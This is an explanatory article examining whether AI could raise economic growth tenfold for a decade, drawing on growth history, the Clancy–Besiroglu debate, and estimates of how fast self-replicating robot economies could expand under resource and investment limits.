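# Could AI raise economic growth tenfold for a decade, and what would ideas have to do?

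## What does tenfold growth for a decade mean?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the richest countries, it has been remarkably steady. Average income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since 1870, and on the chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), even the Great Depression and the recovery around the Second World War look like small departures from that trend. The economist Charles Jones gives the same figure for a 150-year period in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

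Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could break the pattern. They expect machines that can do most human work to raise growth to at least ten times its usual rate and keep it there for at least ten years, which they call explosive growth. They usually argue that such machines would also do research, and that some of their discoveries would be ways to build better machines, which would then make further discoveries sooner. Whether a tenfold decade depends on this process is less obvious than it sounds, and the answer depends heavily on what exactly is being claimed.

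### Ten times what?

The fullest definition comes from *The Great Inflection*, a debate that the magazine Asterisk published in June 2023. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, took the sceptical side, and Tamay Besiroglu, associate director of the research group Epoch AI, was the advocate. They debated over several months. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the annual growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade.

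Tom Davidson, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) whether the world economy, which has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, could grow by 30% a year. His *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) formally defines explosive growth as any annual growth of world output above 30%, with no minimum duration. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds the condition that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out recoveries from disasters. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it then rebounded to 95, output would grow by 36% in the recovery year but remain below its earlier peak.

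The two versions start from different baselines. Clancy multiplied 2%, the growth of income per person, to get 20%, while Davidson multiplied 3%, the growth of total world output, to get 30%. World output grows faster than income per person in the leading countries because the population also grows and poorer countries catch up by adopting methods that richer ones already use. The 3% baseline still holds. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

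People in this debate switch between the two thresholds. Besiroglu himself at one point spoke of about 20% growth in world output, and Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a range of 20–30% to define what she called transformative AI. Because growth compounds, ten years at 20% multiply output by 6.2 (1.2 to the tenth power), while ten years at 30% multiply it by 13.8.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
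|---|---|---|
| 2% (income per person, past century) | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% (world output, past century) | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Someone who earns $50,000 today would earn about $61,000 after ten years of ordinary growth and about $310,000 after ten years at 20%. A decade of 20% growth would satisfy Besiroglu's wording as Clancy read it but still fall far short of Davidson's 30%. Population growth accounts for little of the difference, because if the population rises by 1% a year, 30% growth in world output still raises income per person by almost 29%.

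On either baseline, the decade would contain about 90 years of ordinary growth. Income takes 92 years to grow 6.2-fold at 2% a year, and output takes 89 years to grow 13.8-fold at 3%. Davidson's figure of 100 years of progress in ten comes from multiplying ten by ten, which ignores that slow growth also compounds. Clancy remarked that ninety years was once enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. Davidson's example is electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Clancy closed the debate by proposing that the two meet again once income per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% annual growth and six years at 20%.

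All these figures describe the whole economy. Davidson allows some fields to speed up much more than others, so long as the total grows ten times faster, but total growth is hard to raise. If a tenth of the economy doubled in a year while the rest grew by 2%, total output would rise by just under 12%. Clancy added that the products of a sector with explosive progress may become cheap, so the sector would make up less and less of measured output unless demand for them expanded enormously. Spectacular advances in one field are therefore weak evidence that growth in the whole economy could rise tenfold.

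### Where output comes from

Output is the value of all the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, such as cars, haircuts and medical appointments. Economists call a country's total output gross domestic product (GDP) and the world's total gross world product. Output also equals population multiplied by average income, so it can double because the population doubles or because average income does.

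In a bakery, for example, output is the bread, say 1,000 loaves a day. Capital is the ovens, mixers and building, which people made earlier and now use to make something else. Labour is the bakers' work. If the owner opens a second bakery with identical equipment and the same number of bakers, output doubles to 2,000 loaves a day, but output per baker and per oven stays the same.

Now suppose one of the bakers finds a better way to let the dough rise, and the original shop makes 1,100 loaves with the same ovens and staff. Output per unit of capital and labour combined has gone up by 10%. This ratio is total factor productivity, or TFP, and it is economists' usual measure of what ideas contribute to production. It is an indirect measure because it includes anything that raises output without extra capital or labour.

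Every bakery in the world can use the new method at once, whereas only one can use a given oven at a time. Such an idea is nonrival. Besiroglu's examples were the chain rule in calculus and the programming language Python, which he contrasted with a building, where each additional occupant leaves less space for the others. He credited the economist Paul Romer with seeing how much follows from this. Doubling all the capital and labour in an economy should double output, because people could set up a copy of everything that already exists. But the doubled economy can also put twice as much into looking for ideas, and all of it benefits from each idea found, so output more than doubles.

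The last term is research effort, which means the people, machines and computing power used to find new ideas, adjusted for quality. In the bakery, it would be the hours and test batches that went into the new method, with an hour from a gifted food chemist counting for more than an hour from a novice. According to Jones's *AI and Economic Growth*, living standards grow over the long run at a pace set by growth in the number of people looking for ideas, and that number ultimately depends on population. Population grows slowly, but AI systems could multiply as fast as someone can build computers to run them, which is why people are interested in AI that does research.

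### Faster growth comes in four kinds

"AI will speed up growth" can mean at least four different things, and arguments for one of them often pass for arguments for another.

AI might raise the level of output once. Suppose every office adopts a new tool, output ends up 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, and growth then returns to 2% a year. People are permanently richer, but the economy grows no faster than before.

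Alternatively, the growth rate might rise to a new level and stay there. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, two economists who have reviewed the theory of AI and growth, give an example in which machines build machines. In their simplest case, the growth rate depends on how many new machines one machine can build in a year. If each machine builds a fifth of a new one a year, does nothing else and never wears out, the number of machines grows at a constant 20% a year for as long as the process lasts.

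If engineers keep improving those machines, so that each builds more copies this year than last, the growth rate itself rises. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. In an earlier version of the review, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), Trammell and Korinek called growth whose rate rises without limit over time a "Type I growth explosion."

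In their "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If an economy doubles in four years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years, so output has no finite value at year eight. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules it out, as it rules out any growth that compounds for ever, and that the realistic question is whether an economy could follow such a path for a while before land, energy or something else stops it. Toby Ord of Oxford University, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), similarly doubts that anyone working on these models expects the infinity to arrive, and treats it as a sign that the model must fail at some earlier point.

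Ord also shows that a growth rate can keep rising without output ever becoming infinite. If the rate doubles every ten years, from 2% to 4% to 8% and so on, output soon becomes enormous but is finite on every date. If the rate instead doubles every time output doubles, output reaches infinity by a finite date. Many standard models of AI progress use an equation in which any growth faster than exponential ends in infinity, so their readers can easily assume that all such growth does.

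Besiroglu's definition requires only the second kind of growth, and only for ten years. The growth rate has to jump to 20% and stay there, but it doesn't have to keep rising, and nothing has to approach infinity. Acceleration alone isn't enough. If an economy grows by 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and so on up to 20% in the tenth, its growth accelerates throughout the decade, but it ends up only 2.8 times as large as it began and grows at the required rate in only one year.

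A one-time rise in output can also meet the definition if it is very large and takes about ten years. While it lasts, a 6.2-fold rise spread evenly over a decade is indistinguishable from steady growth of 20% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a simple model in which machines take over 90% of all tasks and, on one plausible assumption about how well tasks can replace one another, output rises 100-fold. A rise of that size would average 20% a year even if it took 25 years. The growth in this model is temporary and doesn't require ideas to lead to further ideas. However, the 100-fold figure is on the high side because the model assumes an unlimited number of machines, and Erdil and Besiroglu rank this argument below their others.

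### The argument from ideas, and the odds

Davidson describes the argument from ideas as a loop. More ideas produce better software, better computers and more wealth to spend on both. These let people run more AI systems, which produce more ideas. In his account, a similar loop with people instead of AI systems sped up growth over thousands of years until about 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier.

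This claim is often accompanied by a stronger one, that growth can reach ten times its old rate *only* if ideas lead to more ideas at an accelerating pace. The stronger claim assumes that nothing else could produce even a constant 20%, which the loop does not establish. Machines that copy themselves at a fixed rate look like a counterexample, at least in theory. An accelerating loop can also fail to produce ten years of growth at the required rate, because it starts too low or reaches its limits too early.

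Clancy and Besiroglu both estimated the chance of explosive growth if someone builds AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do. Besiroglu put it at 65%. Clancy put it at 10 to 20%, with most of that probability near the bottom of the explosive range. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, which introduced the debate to his readers, he called growth of 20% a year or more "pretty unlikely".

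These estimates assume that such AI arrives, so they are not forecasts of what will happen. Besiroglu thought it about 80% likely to arrive this century, which lowers his overall estimate to roughly 50%. Erdil and Besiroglu also put the odds at about even. Davidson's overall estimate for 2100 was at least 10%, based on a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI comes in time and a chance of more than a third that explosive growth then follows. The second figure falls between the two debaters' estimates, although Davidson used a higher threshold of 30% growth. He described his central estimate, around 25% overall, as unstable. Besiroglu ended the debate less sure than he began it, and suggested that anything from 25 to 75% would be a fair reading of the conflicting evidence.

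Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that a feedback loop is possible. Clancy granted that AI can create ideas as minds do, which electricity could not, and that mainstream growth models imply explosive growth once machines can replace people everywhere. But he doubted that those models hold so far outside the experience that economists built them to explain, and he expected many small obstacles to slow machines in taking over the remaining tasks. Besiroglu thought most of those obstacles would give way once the number of digital workers could grow as fast as the supply of computer chips.

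## Has growth ever risen tenfold or run this fast?

Growth in world output has risen tenfold at least twice since farming began, but both rises were slow. In the historical series that Davidson used, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. In the best-documented period, the nineteenth century, growth in income per person rose only fourfold, from 0.5% to 2% a year, according to Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

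Growth has stayed near 3% since the second rise. Some people expect another rise before long because the second was so much quicker than the first. But if the intervals had kept shrinking in proportion, growth would have gone from 3% to 30% in about 40 years, reaching 30% in the 1940s.

### Foraging, farming and industry

Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so world output grew about as fast as the population. The table shows Kremer's population figures alongside estimates of how long world output took to double, from Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

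| Way of life | World population growth per year | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging (200,000 to 10,000 BCE) | under 0.00073% | about 224,000 years |
| Early farming (10,000 BCE to year 1) | 0.037% | about 900 years |
| Later farming (year 1 to 1600) | 0.073% | about 900 years |
| Industry (population: 1960s) | 2.0% | 6 to 15 years |

The early figures are rough and come from very few sources. Kremer took most of his estimates up to 1900 from a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Brad DeLong used much the same estimates to build the output series (DeLong 1998) that Hanson adapted. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early numbers were hypothetical, but wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020).

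The harshest assessment is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. If 255 million people were alive in year 1, instead of the usual estimate of 170 million, population growth would have been about 0.04% a year before then and 0.05% after, and the apparent doubling of growth within the farming era would almost vanish. Such errors are far too small to explain the gap in growth rates between the foraging and industrial eras.

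### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer, an economist, explained the acceleration as a feedback loop. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, so a larger population invents more, and everyone can use each invention. In a poor farming society, better methods mean more food, and more food supports more people until income falls back to subsistence. The larger population then invents faster. If the loop works this way, a population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

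Kremer tested this on 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with roughly half a percentage point more population growth a year, and population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. When he gave long periods more weight than short, noisy ones, the share fell to 62%, but the size of the effect barely changed. Kremer pointed out that random errors in the data should hide the pattern, because an undercount makes the population look too small and the growth that follows look too fast. That argument does not apply to systematic errors, such as those introduced when a historian fills gaps with a guess about how populations usually grow.

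His other test works with much rougher data. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer assumed that all five started with similar technology and populations proportional to their land area. By 1500 their technology ranked in order of land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, while Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and fire-making. Flinders Island's people had died out thousands of years earlier.

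Chance alone would produce this order once in 120 times. But five regions make a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia. Kremer's simple model also fits the ranking better than it fits the numbers. When he set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted only about a sixth of the density he recorded for the Americas.

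In Kremer's account, the loop between population and ideas eventually caused its own end. Technology began to advance faster than population could grow, so income per person rose above subsistence. Extra income had at first allowed more children to survive, but as incomes rose further, parents had fewer children, partly because higher wages meant giving up more pay to spend time raising them. Growth in output then made people richer instead of more numerous, so new ideas no longer increased the number of inventors.

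The growth rate of the world's population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extrapolated the earlier trend and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

### One long acceleration or a few jumps?

Roodman applied the same idea to world output since 10,000 BCE. In his model, growth tends to rise as the economy gets larger, and random shocks represent events such as the Black Death. He fitted the model to the data and ran it thousands of times from 2019. Half the runs reached infinite output by 2047, with a 95% range of about 16 years either side. A simpler curve through the same data passes $500 trillion (in 1990 dollars) in 2037. Output was $74 trillion in 2019, so getting there would take average growth of about 11% a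 year.

Roodman read the infinity as a sign that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, not as a literal prediction. When he added natural resources to a related model and let production deplete them, output exploded and then crashed.

His model also fails to predict the two most recent changes in growth. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was larger than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the earlier growth to the data. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. According to Davidson, models of this type typically imply that world growth should already be about 7%. When he made a similar model start from the actual rate, about 3.5%, it predicted that explosive growth would arrive around 40 years later than it had before.

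Hanson, also an economist, described the same history as a series of separate jumps. In his account, foraging, farming and industry each grew at a roughly constant rate. A faster way of producing things started small inside the old economy and eventually took it over. Farming did this around 4900 BCE. He found that each new way of producing things grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and that his curves missed the data by under 2% on average, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbolic curve.

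Hanson's preferred version implied that after another jump of similar size, the economy would double every two weeks or so. In the summary of a later version, he puts the doubling time in days and calls the evidence for this weak. The evidence comes from only a handful of past growth modes, and the forecasts have not matched events so far. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. In the same version, industry doubles output every 6.3 years once farming's influence fades, and it overtakes the older part of the economy in 2020. World growth should then have been nearly 6% and rising, but in 2025 it was 3.5%.

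It is still an open question whether history shows one continuous acceleration or several jumps. Garfinkel found little support for a long acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, and thought a single change of pace around that time fitted the data at least as well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but thought a model with three separate growth rates fitted the more reliable data since 1500 badly, even though it has more parameters to adjust and so should fit better. Growth clearly sped up over those centuries, as a continuous acceleration would predict.

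The answer affects how much history can tell us about when growth might speed up again. If growth speeds up whenever the loop is intact, restoring the loop should speed it up again. If history consists of a few jumps, the record gives us almost no way to predict when the next one would come. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, points out that another jump is still possible, since an economy that has switched to a faster mode before might do so again.

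### The fastest decades on record

Individual countries have grown much faster than the world as a whole. China's output rose by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, according to Davidson, enough to multiply it by 2.5 every ten years. Besiroglu also cites double-digit growth in South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong, and argues that, given such cases, no one should treat explosive growth as almost impossible. Even so, China's rate was less than half the lower threshold of 20%.

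Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, has passed even the 30% threshold. In 1989 it produced about $390 per person in 2010 dollars, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*. It then discovered large oil reserves. Between 1996 and 2004 its output per person grew by an average of 40% a year, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Country Economic Memorandum* (2025).

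Equatorial Guinea's total output rose about 28-fold in the ten years to 2004, or 39% a year, based on the yearly figures in Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025*. Output grew by 150% in 1997 alone, but by less than 20% in four of the ten years. The economy later shrank in eight of the eleven years from 2013 to 2023. Oil and gas still made up nearly 46% of output in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update* (2025). Guyana, which began pumping offshore oil in December 2019, has had a similar boom, but for less than ten years.

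Growth from catching up or striking oil doesn't show that the world's most advanced economies could grow this fast. China could buy or copy machines and methods that other countries had spent decades developing. A country can become rich this way without inventing much, as Kremer observed of Belgium. But a country has less left to copy as it catches up, and the leading economies have nobody ahead of them to copy.

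Equatorial Guinea's growth also depended on the rest of the world, which bought its oil. Its output had been so small that the first wells multiplied it. The world as a whole has no outside customers, and if every country had found as much oil per person, the price would have collapsed.

These decades do answer a simpler objection, that people could never build, hire and adjust so quickly. Davidson notes that explosive growth would be only about three times as fast as China's, and that managers already run businesses that grow by 30% a year. But a fast-growing business can draw workers and supplies from a much larger economy, and the world economy cannot.

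### Why electricity and computers left growth near 2%

Clancy drew the opposite lesson from the twentieth century. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet none is easy to see on a chart of US growth. He argued that AI could be just as important without raising the growth rate.

Besiroglu replied that none of those technologies could replace human labour in general. An electric motor can turn a lathe and a computer can add up the accounts, but a factory with both still needs people for the rest of the work. So the number of workers and inventors depended on births, and human populations cannot grow by more than about 5% a year. AI that could do any job would remove that limit.

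In their own paper, Erdil and Besiroglu count the steady growth of the twentieth century as evidence for this view. If economic growth ultimately depends on the number of people, its long-run maximum should be close to the fastest rate at which populations grow, about 3% a year, and the world economy has grown at about that rate. The timing fits less well, because world population growth kept rising until 1968, about a century after US income growth had settled at 2%.

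Clancy was not persuaded that AI would differ so much from earlier machines. Cranes replaced dockworkers, robots replaced assembly-line workers, and electronic computers replaced the clerks who did calculations by hand. Firms could have built as many of these machines as they wanted, and the displaced workers moved to other work. Rising wages increased the incentive to automate the remaining jobs, and spending on research grew, but economic growth did not rise. By 2023, a decade of enormous increases in the computing power used for AI had not raised it either.

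Besiroglu answered that earlier machines took over small parts of a job at a time. Each needed engineers to design it and costly changes to everything around it, whereas an AI with all of a person's abilities could take over many tasks at once. The two agreed that explosive growth would require automation to speed up sharply or become complete. The twentieth century is therefore good evidence about gradual, partial automation, but not about machines that could replace workers in general, because none existed.

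Besiroglu's case would be weaker if growth had stopped accelerating for another reason, such as new ideas becoming much harder to find. Adding artificial workers might then not restart the acceleration. Davidson checked this explanation against several growth models. In those models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output, even though ideas were getting harder to find. With smaller families, the acceleration would have ended even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. He concluded that smaller families were probably the main cause, but thought it reasonable to remain unsure.

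## Could more machines do it without better ideas?

Smaller families may have broken the link between output and the number of workers. Machines that could do everything workers do would restore it, because an economy could use its output to build more machines. In theory, output could then grow by 20 or 30% a year even if nobody had another useful idea.

### More ovens, same bakers

Suppose a bakery doubles its ovens but hires no one. The first extra oven helps, because the bakers spend less time waiting, but the last ones stand empty. An economy with a fixed workforce has the same problem. Capital earns roughly a third of all income, so in the standard model, doubling every machine and building raises output by only about 26%.

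How fast capital grows depends on how much of their output people invest, how much output each unit of capital yields, and how quickly capital wears out, which economists call depreciation:

*growth of capital = (share of output invested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation*

Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Each dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year. People invest 8 of those cents, and 5 cents' worth of capital wears out, so capital grows by 3% a year.

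If the workforce and technology stay the same, 3% more capital produces only about 1% more output. Output per dollar of capital then falls slightly below 40 cents, so capital grows more slowly the following year. Growth stops once capital is worth four years of output, because the 20% of output that people invest is then just enough to replace what wears out. By then, output has risen by about a quarter. If people invested 62.5% of output instead, output would eventually rise 2.2-fold, far less than the 6.2-fold rise from a decade of 20% growth.

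Rich economies have escaped this limit by finding ideas that make workers more productive.

### Machines that build machines

Suppose robots can do the bakers' work and can also build ovens and more robots. Doubling the machines then doubles everything the bakery needs except land and raw materials, so output doubles too. Each dollar of capital still yields 40 cents no matter how much capital there is, so the equation gives the same growth rate every year.

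On its own, this only makes 3% growth permanent. For 20% growth, the share of output invested multiplied by output per unit of capital must equal 25%. If people still invest 20% of output, each dollar of capital must produce $1.25 of output a year, about three times as much as before. If they invest 40%, each dollar must produce about 63 cents. If capital is no more productive than before, they must invest 62.5%. Growth of 30% requires either capital that is 4.4 times as productive, with investment still at 20%, or investment of 87.5% of output.

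Productivity has to rise only once. If engineers tripled the output of each machine and all research then stopped permanently, growth would stay at 20% for as long as land and materials lasted.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not, because a limited number of people would still have to put the better ideas to use. On one common estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, automating research would raise long-run growth by only half. They add that it could still matter a great deal by helping the machines that automate production arrive sooner.

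They also point out that such machines don't have to be cheap at first. If people can build a machine that does all work at some price, ordinary growth will eventually push wages above that price, and firms will start to buy it. This could take a very long time, so the argument supports fast growth happening someday better than it supports fast growth happening soon.

### What the robots would have to do

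Full automation of production is a lot to assume. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), Besiroglu cited estimates that people could do about 30% of American jobs remotely, and said that automating those would not be enough. Machines would also have to mine ore, pour concrete, repair furnaces and maintain one another.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks this would follow from AI that could do all human cognitive work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that the main thing robots lack is good control. People have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them today. AI-controlled robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But mechanical arms have mostly done work where a person couldn't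 be present and someone would pay a high price, so their success is weaker evidence that robots could run a steelworks cheaply and reliably.

Growth in today's robot industry also doesn't show that robots can reproduce. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separately models androids built in factories that people run and androids that help to build more androids. The second kind of production is hypothetical, and only the first has a forecast to calibrate it.

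Robots look like a good investment if they work. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. If it works around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a price of $100,000 and still estimates a return of 200% a year. These returns assume today's wages, but a growing number of robots would push down the price of the work they do. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) therefore distinguishes machines that can physically copy themselves from machines that earn enough to pay for their copies.

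Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be for output to grow by 30% a year with no technical progress. They estimated that enough computing to match one human worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a rough figure for the computation a brain performs. At that price, investing 20% of output would be enough for 30% growth. AI workers this cheap would provide the single large rise in output per unit of capital required in the example above.

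The required investment depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. By the same formula, the economy would have to invest about 75% of its output if each AI worker cost $100,000, and all of it at $150,000. The $15,000 figure covers computing but not robot bodies, and estimates of the brain's computation span several orders of magnitude. Chips have become cheaper since 2023, which reduces the required investment. If the machines wore out at 30% a year, the required investment at $15,000 would double to 40% of output.

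### How quickly could factories copy themselves?

The most detailed estimates come from Binder's series on the subject. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, coal and electricity bought by a steel mill, along with data on the equipment and buildings they hold. Binder modelled an economy in which robots and computing replace all workers and other production methods stay as they were in 2017. He then used a technique from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest together.

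If all output were reinvested, this economy would double in about nine to 14 months, allowing for construction delays and costlier mining. Part of the speed comes from longer working hours. Construction firms now work about 40 hours a week and mines about 46, while power plants already run for about 140 of the week's 168 hours. The cost of the robots matters less. If they and their computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years, even at today's working hours.

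Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar doubling time of about one year for robot factories that use current physical technology. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, according to the same essay.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), Binder also let firms switch to other existing methods. Many factories use expensive machinery to save on wages, so if labour became nearly free, older methods with more workers and less equipment would often be better. Firms could also do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, though he considers several of the underlying estimates uncertain.

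| What doubles | Time to double |
|---|---|
| World's robots, most recent doubling | 6 years |
| Energy output, starting from today's US economy | 4 to 5 years |
| Fully automated economy, some output consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Fully automated economy, all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| The same, with methods suited to cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

Construction time becomes a tighter limit as growth speeds up. In a simple version of Binder's model, the number of machines doubles every eight months if new ones enter service immediately, but takes almost twelve months to double if each new one needs six months to enter service. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

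Growth would be slowest at the start, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and services and relatively little of the machinery needed to make more machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models the change industry by industry, assuming that a planner directs investment as well as possible and never lets consumption fall below its present level. Binder uses energy output as a rough measure of the size of the economy. If people invest half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

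If each later doubling also took 2.3 years, energy output would be about 11 times its original size ten years after full automation. That is more than ten years of 20% growth would produce, but less than ten years of 30% growth. Growth would average only 17% a year until the first doubling, so a decade with growth above 20% every year would have to start later. With 30% of output invested, which is roughly today's saving rate, the same calculation gives only a 5.5-fold rise in the first ten years.

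Advanced computer chips could be another bottleneck. One commenter on Part 1 argued that the industry is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to make, that extra spending might not double production every year. Binder replied that chips would be a small share of the capital required, but conceded that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips with a larger industry. Besiroglu notes that production of data-centre chips has at least doubled each year for several years, and that Chinese electric-car production has grown just as fast. But both industries are small parts of the economy.

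### Land, energy and minerals

Machines still need space, power and materials, and factories can't make more land. Besiroglu would count a material as a real barrier only if producers couldn't increase its supply tenfold or a hundredfold, couldn't replace it with something else, and couldn't make a good enough product another way. He knew of no material that met all three conditions.

Copper comes fairly close to meeting the first condition. Miners now dig ore that contains about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, the ore would contain about 0.15%, and miners would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the metal is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. But copper fails the second condition. An aluminium cable with 1.6 times the cross-sectional area can carry the same current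 and weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, which is abundant.

Oil would run short sooner, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder calculates that, at today's costs, an economy running on solar and nuclear power would double about every two years instead of every year. That is still growth above 30% a year if people reinvest everything, but consumption would reduce it.

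Land and sunlight leave more room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land grew in proportion to output, it would cover about a fifth of the habitable total after a decade of 30% growth. A second such decade would require almost three times the habitable total. Trammell and Korinek put energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, so 13.8 times as much would still be under 0.3%.

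Such limits would bring back some diminishing returns well before anything ran out. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. If their share stayed at 5%, raising output 13.8-fold would take about 16 times as much capital, so each unit of capital would produce about 13% less by the end of the decade. This would slow growth only modestly over ten years, but without new ideas it would eventually stop it.

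A slow, steady flow of new ideas would be enough to prevent that. In their model, the long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to natural resources. If technology improved by a constant 1% a year, output would eventually grow by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy that still depended on human workers. But starting from the 3% growth in the earlier example, the economy would take more than two centuries to get close to that rate. Raising growth tenfold for a decade would therefore still require highly productive machines or very heavy investment from the start.

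Growth has stopped accelerating before, which gives some reason to expect an obstacle that nobody has identified. From that record alone, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 40% chance of another such bottleneck before growth rises tenfold. They lowered the figure after looking at particular resources, but still thought growth might speed up only briefly, without reaching 30% a year.

### Would people invest so much?

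According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital. Extra factories are of little use without workers, but if robots could staff them, investment would earn far higher returns. He expects countries and companies would then reinvest heavily to avoid falling behind their rivals. Such an economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output. Some East Asian countries have already saved 40% of their income.

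But higher returns don't always lead people to save more. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years may prefer to spend more now, and so may someone who fears a catastrophe. Trammell and Korinek point out that saving also depends on who owns the machines. People who live mainly on income from capital tend to save more than wage earners, but retired owners may want to spend what they have.

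People would also have to want the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand for existing kinds of goods could therefore absorb most of a 13.8-fold rise, if the people who want them could afford them.

Even then, a tenfold rise in physical output might not count as explosive growth. Binder measures steel, electricity and machinery, and deliberately does not convert them into GDP, because their prices would collapse. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where machines can build machines but people are still needed to make consumer goods. If capital contributes a third of the value of those goods, the number of machines has to grow by about 70% a year for consumption to grow by 20%. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with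 Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

### The ideas it would still take

Economic growth could be ten times faster for a decade without ideas generating more ideas at an accelerating rate. Once machines could do all the work cheaply enough, heavy investment could produce ten years of 20% growth without further advances in technology, and probably 30% under Binder's more favourable assumptions. But creating those machines would require at least one very large advance in AI and robotics. Until they exist, human labour stays scarce and extra capital soon yields too little to be worth the investment.

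Research that speeds itself up might bring that advance sooner, and it might make up for robots that turned out too expensive or people who chose to invest too little. Besiroglu didn't expect technology to stand still. He used the fixed-technology calculation to show that explosive growth was possible even under weaker assumptions. When his interviewer asked which argument he found most convincing, he chose the one in which AI also produces new ideas.

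## When do ideas beget ideas at an accelerating rate?

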